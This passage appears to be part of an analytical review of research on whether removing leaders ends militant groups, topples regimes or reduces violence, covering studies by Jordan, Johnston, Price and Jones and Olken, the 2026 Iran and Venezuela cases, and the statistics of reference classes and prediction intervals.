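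Scholars also dispute whether terrorist groups and insurgencies belong in the same study. Jordan included insurgencies if they attacked civilians, and Johnston included them whether or not they did. Megan Stewart, reviewing Jordan's book in a collection introduced by Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, argues that the traits Jordan associates with resilience are the ones that distinguish insurgencies from terrorist groups. If she is right, Jordan has shown that insurgencies survive the removal of their leaders better than small terrorist groups do. That is hard to reconcile with Johnston's results, which are the most favourable to removal and come entirely from insurgencies.

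### Ending a group and reducing its violence

Whether removing a leader reduces a group's violence is a separate question from whether it ends the group. A group can survive but become less dangerous, or it can kill more people as it declines after losing its leader. Findings on violence conflict more than findings on survival.

When adjusted for region and type of attempt, Johnston's estimates imply about 52% fewer insurgent attacks and 86% fewer deaths after successful attempts. Without those adjustments, neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

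That sensitivity is a reason for caution, because if luck decides which attempts succeed, adjusting for other factors shouldn't change the answer much. His results for the end of a campaign stay between 26 and 29 points whatever he adjusts for, but his results for violence depend on the adjustments.

By contrast, Rigterink's study of drone strikes in Pakistan found more attacks after strikes that hit a militant leader than after strikes that missed. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when attacks were 47.7% to 70.3% higher.

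The different time spans don't fully explain why Rigterink and Johnston disagree. Johnston used yearly totals, which could hide a short burst of revenge attacks. But three months at Rigterink's rates would raise a year's total by 12% to 18% if the other nine months were normal, so for attacks to halve over the year, they would have to fall steeply in those nine months. More likely, removing leaders has different effects in different conflicts, or one of the estimates is wrong.

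Jordan's 2009 case studies also point to different effects across groups. In the University of Chicago Magazine's account, removing leaders had little effect on the damage done by the FARC, a Marxist insurgency in Colombia, while the Palestinian group Hamas and the Basque separatist group ETA responded with more attacks or deadlier ones. In Jordan's more precise 2011 account of Hamas, Israel's killings may have made each attack less deadly, but the number of attacks rose.

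Miller reports a similar pattern in her later data, where Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as other groups to renew their attacks within a year of a leader's removal. Both kinds of group had lost leaders, so this comparison alone doesn't show that removal caused the attacks.

Studies of a group's violence depend on knowing which attacks it carried out. In the Global Terrorism Database, a widely used public record, 36% of attacks have no known perpetrator, according to Price, who partly for that reason studied whether groups survived instead. Craig Whiteside, another reviewer in Tankel's collection, gives an example from Iraq. Jordan's book, which relied on this database, lists 68 attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005 and 5 in 2006. American forces killed the group's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006, so the figures look like evidence that his death crippled it.

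In fact the group was near the height of its power and close to taking over a whole province. Whiteside collected 1,104 public statements that the movement issued in 2006, and he says more than 90% of those he gathered for 2006 and 2007 claimed at least one attack. Johnston took his data on deaths and attacks from the same database. The period he studied ends before the worst of the war in Iraq, but undercounting elsewhere could also distort his results.

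Attack counts also don't show who the victims are. In *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), Abrahms and Potter argue that ordinary fighters in a militant group have stronger reasons than their leaders to attack civilians. In a sample of groups from the Middle East and North Africa, they found that those without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. They also examined drone strikes along the Afghanistan-Pakistan border and found that as the strikes weakened militant groups' leadership, the groups became much less selective about whom they attacked. If that holds generally, removing a leader could reduce the total number of attacks while increasing the danger to civilians.

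The difference between these outcomes is especially clear for drug cartels. Price cites a leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection, which found that removing key cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. He also notes that the cocaine industry did not suffer a catastrophic blow when a US-Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. Both findings concern the supply of drugs, which rival traffickers can maintain even if one cartel collapses, and not the number of murders. An official considering the removal of a Mexican cartel leader would need separate forecasts for the cartel, the drug trade and the number of murders.

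### Why some groups survive

Price argues that leaders of terrorist groups are hard to replace because the groups are violent, secret and held together by shared values. Violent groups tend to rely on a leader's charisma, and secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how the group works. Leaders may also fear rivals too much to train a successor. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Maoist group Shining Path in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to lead in his absence. Cartels are also violent and secret, but the money attracts a steady supply of new bosses.

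This account fits some groups very well. Price's examples include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose beliefs mixed Buddhism with Christian prophecies about the end of the world and were hard to explain. It lost more than 90% of its members after police arrested its leader. But Price did not test the explanation, because he treated all terrorist groups as sharing the three traits. Jordan objects that such a theory predicts that removing leaders will work in nearly every case, and cannot explain why many groups survive.

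Freeman (2014) argues in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* that removing a leader is most likely to work while the leader still performs functions the group depends on, and that a leader's role changes as the organisation does. This would explain why a group's age matters. His case studies from Algeria, Peru and Japan illustrate the theory but are too few to show how often it holds.

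Jordan's own theory is that groups survive the loss of a leader if they have a bureaucracy, local support and an ideology that doesn't depend on the leader. A bureaucracy provides rules for choosing a successor and officials who keep working in the meantime. Local support brings in money and recruits. Religious and separatist ideas are often rooted in a community, so they outlast the person who preached them.

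The death of Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, seems to have helped create the bureaucracy that made later removals less effective. According to Whiteside, Zarqawi was a controversial foreigner, and his death let the group replace him with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat who had the right religious and family credentials. Fear of further killings led the group to adopt a standard succession procedure that gave authority to the position instead of the person. The group grew into Islamic State, and when its leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, none of its branches abroad renounced their allegiance.

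Hamas is an example of a group with popular support. It ran schools, religious institutions and social services. Jordan's book counts 81 incidents in which Hamas leaders were targets. In 2004, Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmad Yassin and Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi. Jordan argues that outrage over these and other killings increased support for the group, which won the 2006 Palestinian elections.

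Her data end in 2016, eight years before Israel killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. It is hard to test her theory on those killings because Israel was also waging large military campaigns against both groups, so any later decline could result from losing fighters, weapons and territory as well as leaders.

Jordan tested bureaucracy and popular support mostly through indirect measures, assuming that older and larger groups have more bureaucracy and that religious and separatist groups have more support. Case studies of Hamas, Shining Path and al-Qaeda add some detail. Price measured a group's structure by whether it had one leader or several, which he admits is a weak measure. The number of leaders made no difference to a group's survival. So neither study shows directly that bureaucracy protects a group, although the Iraqi example makes it plausible.

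Even a well-documented case can support both sides. Johnston writes that the capture of Shining Path's leader, Guzmán, in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan writes that its activity fell significantly only after the arrest of his successor in 1999, and she attributes the decline mainly to the group's loss of public support. A government might call Guzmán's capture a success because the group no longer threatened to take over the state, while Jordan could reasonably call it a failure because the attacks continued.

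Researchers have tested loss of control more directly than the other explanations. A militant group that acts as a single body should become less capable, and perhaps more cautious, when it loses its leader. But if subordinates have aims of their own, removing the leader frees them to pursue those aims. The change in targets that Abrahms and Potter found fits this second account, as does the increase in attacks that Rigterink found. Abrahms and Potter also traced the process in the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group. During the uprising that began in 2000, pressure on its leaders allowed low-level members to act on their own, and the group turned to terrorism.

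Many analysts worry that removing a leader will break a group into small cells that are harder to find. Johnston replies that scattered cells also find it harder to communicate and organise large attacks, and that there is little evidence that removals break groups up in this way. Jordan's qualitative research suggests that groups that were already decentralised survive removals well, but she accepts that a group forced to scatter by the loss of its leader might be weaker.

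*Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) combined data on alliances between militant groups with data on leader removals, and found that removals can also break up alliances. This could matter a great deal, because in Price's data groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end. Nobody has yet shown that groups collapse because a leader's removal broke up their alliances.

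The last explanation is revenge and martyrdom. After Hamas's chief bomb maker, Yahya Ayyash, was killed in 1996, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people, and Jordan's review describes them as a direct response. Johnston reports no credible evidence of a martyrdom effect, but by this he means that failed attempts did not reduce a government's chance of winning, and a leader who survives an attempt is not a martyr. His data on successful attempts are more relevant. They suggest that any martyrdom effect was on average smaller than the damage to the insurgency, though in some cases revenge may still have done more harm than the removal did good. Jordan also warns, according to Wilson Quarterly (2010), that a group that survives may become deadlier in later years as younger and more radical leaders take over.

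### The main studies compared

| Study | Question | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 study | Do groups collapse after losing leaders? | Groups that never lost a leader | 53% collapsed, against 70% of the others | Groups that die young rarely live long enough to lose a leader |
| Jordan's 2019 book | Do removals shorten a group's life or reduce its activity? | Groups that did not lose leaders | No overall effect on survival; more activity among the most active groups | Successful removals only; serious undercount of attacks in Iraq |
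| Price | Do terrorist groups end sooner after losing a top leader? | Groups of the same age that had not lost one | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end | No measure of whether a group was already losing |
| Johnston | Do insurgencies end, and does violence fall? | Failed attempts on leaders | Chance of ending 27 points higher; less violence after adjustments | Few attempts, and success may be likelier when a government is already winning |
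| Rigterink | Do groups attack more after a drone strike kills a leader? | Strikes that missed | 47.7% to 70.3% more attacks in three of six months | One country and one kind of campaign |
| Abrahms and Potter | Do groups with weak leadership attack civilians more? | Groups with centralised leadership; changes as strikes weakened leaders | Much less selective violence | Groups with weak leaders may differ in other ways |
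| Blair and colleagues | Do removals break up alliances between groups? | Alliance data matched with data on removals | Removals can end alliances | No link yet shown to a group's collapse |

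## Whether removing heads of state ends wars or changes regimes

Removing a head of state doesn't always bring down the regime, meaning the group that holds power and the rules by which it governs. A regime's fall doesn't always lead to democracy either. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), who compiled data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, note that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

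Some findings on heads of state seem contradictory because researchers measured different outcomes. For example, killing an autocrat appears to make democracy more likely, but autocratic regimes nearly always survive when their leader dies of natural causes.

### Assassinations compared with failed attempts

The best evidence on the effects of assassinating a national leader comes from *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), which compares successful assassinations with failed attempts. According to the working-paper version (Jones and Olken, 2007), they searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts on the most powerful political figure in each country from 1875 to 2004. They found 298 attempts, of which 59 killed the leader. They excluded coups, as well as plots that never led to an attempt. Their main analysis uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker used a weapon,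 about a quarter of which succeeded.

Luck often determined whether an assassination attempt succeeded. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train. Jones and Olken compared successful and failed attempts on eight characteristics of the countries and leaders beforehand, including democracy, war and the leader's time in office. Only population differed noticeably, and with eight comparisons there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would differ that much by luck.

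The table shows the differences between hits and misses, in percentage points. The confidence intervals follow from the standard errors in the working paper.

| Outcome | Difference after a killing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy has become a democracy one year later | +13 | 2 to 24 |
| Autocracy has become a democracy ten years later | +19 | 4 to 34 |
| Autocracy has become a democracy twenty years later | +2 | −15 to 20 |
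| Share of lawful changes of leader over the next 20 years, after an attempt on an autocrat | +19 | 2 to 36 |
| Democracy remains a democracy one year later | −1 | −17 to 15 |
| Large war continues, 1875–2002 | −25 | −54 to 3 |
| Large war continues, 1946–2002 | −10 | −61 to 40 |
| Large war begins in a country without one, 1875–2002 | −2 | −16 to 11 |

The 13-point rise in moves to democracy is the best-known result. Killing the leader of a democracy made no measurable difference, which fits the idea that leaders have more influence where institutions constrain them less.

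The 13-point estimate rests on few cases. About 37 of the 59 murdered leaders were autocrats, so it amounts to roughly five extra countries that became democracies. When Jones and Olken kept only the first attempt on each leader, or only attempts by lone attackers, the estimate fell to about 10 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance. They also counted any country above the midpoint of a standard scale as a democracy, even if it was far from fully democratic.

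The results for war depend on how large the war already was. In wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, killing the leader cut the chance that the war continued by 25 percentage points, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. The data since 1946 contain too few large wars to conclude much from.

Killing a leader tended to make the fighting worse in small conflicts, those with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year. Jones and Olken scored peace as 0, a small conflict as 0.5 and a large one as 1. Countries in a small conflict scored 0.33 higher after a successful assassination than after a failed attempt, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.65. The working paper calls this a 33-percentage-point rise in the chance that the war intensifies, but a conflict that grows from small to large gains only 0.5 on the scale, so the figure is more safely read as an average change in intensity. In a second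 test that makes fewer assumptions, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

New wars were not clearly more or less likely to start after successful assassination attempts than after failed ones. But a failed attempt might also provoke a war, so Jones and Olken also compared years with attempts to similar years without them. Countries at peace became about 6 percentage points more likely to be in a large war after a successful attempt and about 8 points more likely after a failed one. The increase after failed attempts was borderline statistically significant, and the increase after successful ones was not significant. The attempts may have provoked wars, or they may have been the first acts of wars that were coming anyway.

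The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how much an attempt to assassinate an autocrat changes the chance of democracy. A success raised it by about 13 percentage points, and a failure lowered it by about 1. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average gain is 0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5 points. The average gain would be larger for a government whose attempts nearly always succeed, but only if its killings have the same effects as the ones in the data.

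There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply when a foreign state removes a leader. Jones and Olken did not estimate the effect of killings by foreign states separately. Of the attempts with a known number of attackers, 59% involved one person acting alone, and the victims include John F. Kennedy, Yitzhak Rabin and Olof Palme. A killing by a lone citizen doesn't come with a bombing campaign or give the survivors a foreign enemy to unite against. Secret attempts by governments, especially failed ones, may be missing from the data because newspapers never reported them. The data also exclude captures, and coups in which the killers want power for themselves and may have a new government ready.

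### Autocrats who die in office

Natural deaths are useful evidence because a leader's heart attack or cancer usually has little to do with how stable the regime is. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, all from natural causes, according to their summary on the website Good Authority. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign interventions. Another article by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, reposted by the Israeli site Madan, gives a regime survival rate of 92% after 79 deaths in the period up to 2014, so the exact share probably depends on how they defined survival.

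Regimes built around one person are somewhat more fragile. These personalist dictatorships survive the leader's death about 80% of the time, a researcher said in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). In Guinea, one of the exceptions, President Ahmed Sékou Touré died in 1984 before officials had settled the succession, and the army seized power, disbanded the ruling party and abolished the constitution.

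Selection bias probably explains much of the gap between 87% and 43%, because a coup or civil war is often an attack on the regime itself. So an AI system should not use 43% as its base rate for a foreign strike.

The 87% could be too high for killings, however. An ailing ruler's allies have time to agree on a successor, and they aren't under attack while they do it. Jones and Olken found that natural and accidental deaths also made institutional change more likely, but by much less than assassinations did, and only under extreme autocrats. This suggests that surprise or violence adds to the effect of losing a leader, though attackers may also choose autocrats whose countries are already changing.

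These findings are compatible with a 13-point effect on democracy. Few autocracies become democracies in any given year, so even if killing a leader raised the chance of that change by 13 points, most regimes would survive.

### Regime change imposed from abroad

A foreign government that removes a head of state may also choose the replacement. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, compiled the cases of imposed regime change worldwide over the past two centuries. Akarinohon's *Regime change*, an online encyclopedia article, puts the total at 120 leaders removed between 1816 and 2011. The United States has toppled more than 30 since the start of the 20th century, according to the Cato Institute's announcement of a talk by Downes, also titled *Catastrophic Success*.

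Downes finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely in the target state, and doesn't reduce the chance of conflict between that state and the intervener. According to Akarinohon, studies by Downes, Lindsey O'Rourke and Jonathan Monten reach similar conclusions. A Responsible Statecraft review of Downes's book (2021) reports that replacing one leader with another is the most common type of regime change and the type most likely to fail or lead to civil war.

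This result is a problem for governments that see removing the leader as the easy option. The Cato Institute announcement mentions two mechanisms: the target's army may disintegrate, and the new government has to answer to a foreign sponsor. Its leader may provoke a revolt by obeying the sponsor, or come into conflict with the sponsor by giving in to domestic pressure. Downes (2021), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, argues that leaders are especially likely to lose power by force if the intervener installed them without paying much attention to the institutions that would support them.

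Some interventions produced lasting democracies. A review on PRIO's website counts Germany, Japan and Italy after the Second World War as successes, though at great cost, and contrasts them with Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where the regime was easy to remove but hard to replace. The Belfer Center, summarising research by Downes and Monten, warns that weak and poor states, which may look like tempting targets, are the least likely to democratise afterwards.

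This research is closer to the official's problem than data on attacks by lone gunmen, because a foreign state removed the leader. But it is more exposed to selection bias because it has no natural comparison group, such as the failed attempts in assassination research. A state already close to civil war, for example, may be easier to topple. The research also mainly covers cases in which the intervener installed a new leader, whereas a strike may leave the old regime to choose the next one, as happened in Iran.

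### Iran in 2026

In February 2026 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies, considered what a war would do to Iran's government. Its report is classified, but two people familiar with it described it to the Associated Press. According to *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026), the council concluded that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government, even if the attackers killed the current leaders. It saw no powerful or united opposition ready to take over, and it expected the establishment to try to preserve continuity if Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died.

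The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes, which killed Khamenei. On 8 March Iran's leading clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Price and Jalonick write that Mojtaba's views are believed to be even more hardline than his father's.

Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, considered the succession less important than what happened to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects the regime. The Corps had gained more control. By mid-March, US intelligence expected the regime to stay in place for the time being, weaker but more hardline.

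Outsiders could not easily tell who was making the decisions. Mojtaba Khamenei did not appear in public, and Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported in July that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, religious and civilian figures running the country together. In June, President Trump said that the war had removed a first and a second set of leaders, and that the third was "smart" and "very rational".

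In August the new supreme leader put Mohsen Rezaei in charge of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates security and foreign policy. Reuters' *Factbox-Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026) calls him a prominent hardliner and a close ally of Mojtaba Khamenei. Rezaei commanded the Revolutionary Guard during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. Later that month, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reported that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures thought the Guard might now dominate key decisions.

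*Tehran Games* (Azizi, 5 December 2026) argues instead that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power and that Rezaei's rise is part of this. Khamenei, the supreme leader, still communicates only in writing or through deputies. On 30 November Rezaei said that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports, would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to the US naval blockade of Iranian ports. He also named new targets for Iran to attack if the war resumed, which implies that the main fighting has paused without a settlement.

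Nine months after the killing, the regime is still in power and the dispute is unresolved. The intelligence assessment has been right so far, as would a forecast based on how often regimes survive a dictator's death have been. RAND's 20% forecast runs to the end of the year, so it cannot be scored for a few more weeks.

The events don't show what effect killing Khamenei had by itself, because he died at the start of a war that also brought a bombing campaign, the deaths of other senior officials and a blockade. Any of these could have strengthened the Revolutionary Guard. He was also 86, so Iran would probably have had to choose a successor within a few years anyway.

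### Venezuela in 2026

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. As in Iran, power passed to someone from inside the regime.

According to Nederr's *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU*, Rodríguez had given way to the American agenda by June but kept conditions on the political transition. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was calling for a new electoral authority.

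In late October Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" authority but set no date, MercoPress reported in *I am the right person* (2026). She argued that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from within could lead the process. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) adds that she ruled out a vote in the short term, despite opposition demands reported by CNN Chile. By December she was describing the capture as the start of a transformation, but a presidential vote still had no date (Lopez, *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*, 2026).

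Whether this counts as success depends on the aim. Venezuela has become at least somewhat more cooperative, but it is not yet a democracy. If a forecast covered only whether the regime would fall, Iran and Venezuela would count as the same result, even though Iran's new government is blocking a shipping route and Venezuela's is working with Washington.

### Conditions under which removal could topple a regime

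*Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), by Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki of the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that the killings in Iran failed to change the regime. It argues that removing leaders can still work under three conditions.

For a leader's removal to bring down a regime, authority must be so concentrated in the leader that the parts of the state cannot work together without that person. The elite's commitment must also be weakening, because regimes collapse when the people who control the army and police desert them, and a popular uprising alone is rarely enough. There must be no tested way to choose a successor. Heavy military pressure makes all three conditions more likely. Someone inside or outside the country must also be ready to exploit the disruption.

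Toprani and Prochnicki's main example is Nazi Germany. The army, the SS and the party's regional bosses competed for access to Hitler and had little independent authority. His designated successor, Hermann Göring, had no credibility. After Hitler killed himself in April 1945, resistance collapsed almost at once, and no guerrilla movement fought the occupiers. The officers who tried to kill him in July 1944 had also planned a coup and had a government ready to take over, which shows how much preparation overthrowing even a vulnerable regime might require. Toprani and Prochnicki add that killing Hitler in 1940, just after Germany's victory over France, might have changed little because the elite was still loyal.

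The Soviet Union met none of the conditions when Stalin died in 1953. He had dominated the system, but the Communist Party had its own institutions, the security services kept order and the elite wanted the system to survive. China's Communist Party also survived Mao's death.

Iran had prepared for this threat. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guard reorganised into 31 provincial commands that could operate independently, partly because Saddam Hussein's centralised command in Iraq had collapsed quickly in 2003. The supreme leader acted more as an arbiter between rival institutions than as the centre of the system, and a body of clerics was in place to choose his successor. On this account, the failure in Iran is a reason to examine each target more carefully, since analysts can observe these conditions in advance. Toprani and Prochnicki suggest that China has become more vulnerable under Xi Jinping,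 who has concentrated authority and has no visible successor.

Supporters can also cite Jones and Olken, who found that killing autocrats who had ruled for more than ten years raised the chance of democracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for autocrats with shorter tenures. One would expect this gap if long-serving autocrats gather more power, but both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Personalist regimes also survived a leader's natural death slightly less often than other regimes, which is consistent with the same explanation.

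Sceptics can accept most of this and still doubt that it helps anyone decide whether to kill a leader. Hitler died when Allied armies had already overrun most of Germany, so defeat explains both his suicide and his regime's collapse. Toprani and Prochnicki call his regime an extreme outlier and the only clear case that suggests removal works. They also published their conditions after Iran's regime had survived, so the conditions have not yet predicted an outcome in advance. An elite's loyalty is especially hard to judge from outside, because disloyal officials in a dictatorship have strong reasons to hide their disloyalty. If an elite is ready to desert, the regime might fall even without the killing.

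In the Miami Herald commentary, Brian O'Neill, a former senior US intelligence officer, argues that killing leaders can disrupt an organisation or a state but rarely makes it collapse, and that states are even harder to bring down this way than militant groups. A killing also changes who is left to negotiate. In Iran, he writes, Washington now faces leaders who are more hostile and have stronger reasons to prolong the conflict. He thinks governments keep using the tactic partly because a named target and a visible result are easier to present as progress than slow negotiations.

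An example from Athens supports his point about negotiators. Pericles had kept the city to a cautious strategy in its war with Sparta. Toprani and Prochnicki recount that after he died of plague in 429 BC, democracy survived, but nobody had the authority to maintain his restraint, and the Athenians took ever greater risks. If an enemy leader is holding back more aggressive colleagues, removing that leader could make the war worse without threatening the regime.

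The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete. Regimes rarely collapse after a leader's death, but collapse might have been even rarer had the leader lived, so this doesn't prove that removal has no effect. The comparison of successful and failed assassination attempts is the only evidence here designed to measure that effect, and it found one for autocrats. Both camps expect most regimes to survive, but they disagree about whether analysts can identify the exceptions beforehand.

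### How much two new cases add

About 69 of the 79 regimes in Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's data (87%) survived the year after a leader's death. If the regimes in Iran and Venezuela also last a full year, adding them would raise the survival rate only to 88%, or about 71 of 81. It isn't clear that they belong in that set, since Iran's leader died in a foreign attack and Venezuela's is alive.

These two cases don't refute the finding that killing autocrats promotes democracy either. If each removal gave the country a 15% chance of becoming a democracy within a year, there would still be a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) that neither country became one.

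The two cases are stronger evidence against bold promises of regime change. If removing the leader brought down regimes like these 80% of the time, both would survive only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. This assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be. The same US administration acted in both within two months, and its experience in Caracas may have influenced its decision on Tehran.

Single cases can also show how events unfold, which is lost in averages. Iran replaced its leader in eight days during a bombing campaign, so analysts can no longer assume that war will prevent an orderly succession. Venezuela's government changed its policy towards the United States without losing power, which suggests that analysts should forecast a regime's survival and its behaviour separately.

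It is also early to judge Iran and Venezuela. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death, but within three years Nikita Khrushchev had denounced him, reversed major policies and released prisoners. Jones and Olken found a larger effect on democracy ten years after a killing than after one year, though the confidence intervals overlap. An observer in 2036 might therefore classify both cases quite differently than one would today.

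## From an average effect to a single case

Even if the official accepts that removing leaders helps on average, the decision is about one leader, whose removal could turn out much better or worse. The official also has to choose which past cases to average, and that choice alone can make the forecast several times higher or lower.

### Choosing the comparison

In *Revenge of the Experts*, a commentary for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), Rao (2026) argues that once troops are moving or leaders are issuing ultimatums, analysts forecasting war should ask how often other crises got worse. The most obvious reference class, all pairs of countries in all years, gives a base rate that Rao calls almost useless. Most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, are not about to fight, so nearly every warning of war looks alarmist by that standard.

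The International Crisis Behavior project has collected such cases. It counts a dispute as a crisis if leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of these crises have reached full-scale war, and another quarter or so have involved serious clashes.

The rate also depends on which crises the analyst picks. Those that began with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation. The rate was 69% when leaders thought their country's existence was threatened and 37% when the stakes were lower. An analyst could therefore defend either 19% or 69% for a crisis in which a government sees a neighbour's mobilisation as a threat to its existence.

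The same thing happens with militant groups. The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports how often groups in Jordan's first study collapsed after losing a leader. A six-year-old religious group with about 20 members and no formal offices would fit three of her categories.

| Classed by | Reference class | Share that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Groups under 10 years old | Nearly a third |
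| Ideology | Religious groups | Under 5% |
| Structure, judged by size | Groups with fewer than 25 members | 54% |

All three rates come from the same data, yet the highest is more than ten times the lowest. Jordan's theory that bureaucracy protects groups is a reason to give more weight to structure. NDU Press (2023) reports that her book attributes Shining Path's loss of local support to bureaucratic weaknesses. Price would give more weight to age, because he found that removing a leader has less effect the older a group is.

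The study covered only 96 organisations, and few of them can have been tiny, young and religious, so an estimate based only on groups with all three features would be imprecise. If there were five such groups and one collapsed, the rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the same trade-off in life insurance. An insurer that wants to compare a customer only with identical people will find none. If it accepts some differences, it can group people in many ways, which give different death rates. Machine learning doesn't avoid the problem, because training a model amounts to finding such groupings automatically. Roth and Tolbert note that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about individuals.

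They are more optimistic about predictions made in large numbers. Suppose one model gives each of 100 militant groups a 10% chance of collapse and another gives each of them 50%. The number of groups that collapse will discredit at least one of the models. With a single group, the result is compatible with both forecasts whether it collapses or not.

Treating a probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't solve the reference class problem either. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this interpretation, like the other main ones, faces its own version of the problem. Someone who believes the chance is 30% still needs a reason for relying on one set of cases more than another.

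### The average and the next case

Now suppose that everyone agrees on the reference class. In an invented example, researchers find that removing a leader raises the chance that a conflict ends within a year by 10 percentage points on average. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, is 3 points. The effect also varies between conflicts, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The two 95% intervals are then:

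Average effect: 10 ± 1.96 × 3, or about +4 to +16

Effect in the next case: 10 ± 1.96 × √(3² + 15²), or about −20 to +40

Statisticians call the first a confidence interval and the second a prediction interval. The average effect is clearly positive, but if the effects follow a bell curve, removal makes peace less likely in about 26% of conflicts.

Studying more conflicts of the same kind would barely narrow the second interval. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, the effect in the next case could still be anywhere from about −19 to +39. Learning why removal works in some conflicts and not others would help more. If features visible beforehand explained half the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the official's case still had an expected effect of +10, the chance of making things worse would fall to about 18%.

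For example, *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed seven randomised trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average, symptoms fell by 0.51 standard deviations more with steroids than with a placebo, and the confidence interval excluded zero. But the prediction interval for a new setting ran from an improvement of 1.60 to a worsening of 0.58, with a 15% chance that steroids would do no good or cause harm.

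This was not unusual. They examined 479 medical reviews with a statistically significant average effect and some variation between trials. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20%, it included an effect as large as the average one but in the opposite direction.

Johnston's range of 12 to 43 points for ending insurgencies is a confidence interval for an average effect. A prediction interval would be harder to calculate than in medicine, where each trial has treated and untreated patients and so gives its own estimate of the effect. In a single conflict, researchers can see what happened with the leader removed or with the leader in place, but not both, so they can estimate how much effects vary only by comparing groups of conflicts. Johnston's and Rigterink's findings on attacks are inconsistent, which may be a sign that the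 effects vary substantially.

A prediction interval also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Killing a head of state during a large bombing campaign, as happened in Iran, has few close precedents, so a realistic range would be wider than the one the formula gives.

### Targets and bystanders adapt

Political effects vary so much partly because people respond to an intervention, and not always in the same way. In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Jervis argues that unintended consequences are unavoidable in an interconnected world, and that the total effect of people's behaviour is not the sum of their separate actions. Monteiro's *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (2012) sums up the book as "we can never do merely one thing".

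These responses can reverse the sign of an effect. A review of the book, also titled *System Effects*, notes that economists have long known this. For example, suppose losing its leader makes a group 10 percentage points more likely to collapse, but a foreign sponsor responds with money and weapons that make collapse 15 points less likely. Overall, the group is 5 points less likely to collapse. An analyst or AI system that considered only the first step would recommend removing the leader, which would help the group survive.

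A target can adapt years before an intervention. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had decentralised its command partly because Iraq collapsed so quickly in 2003, so an analyst who used Iraq to predict how Iran would cope in 2026 would have relied on a precedent that Iran had already adapted to.

An average based on past cases has the advantage of including the responses that usually followed, but it can't include a response that nobody has tried before, and it can miss responses in other countries. Monteiro points out that experiments, by changing only one thing at a time, leave out the effects that spread through a system. Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts can miss such effects too. If one killing prompts leaders around the world to arrange their succession, that change affects later successes and failures alike, so comparing them won't reveal it.

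### Forecasts that change what they predict

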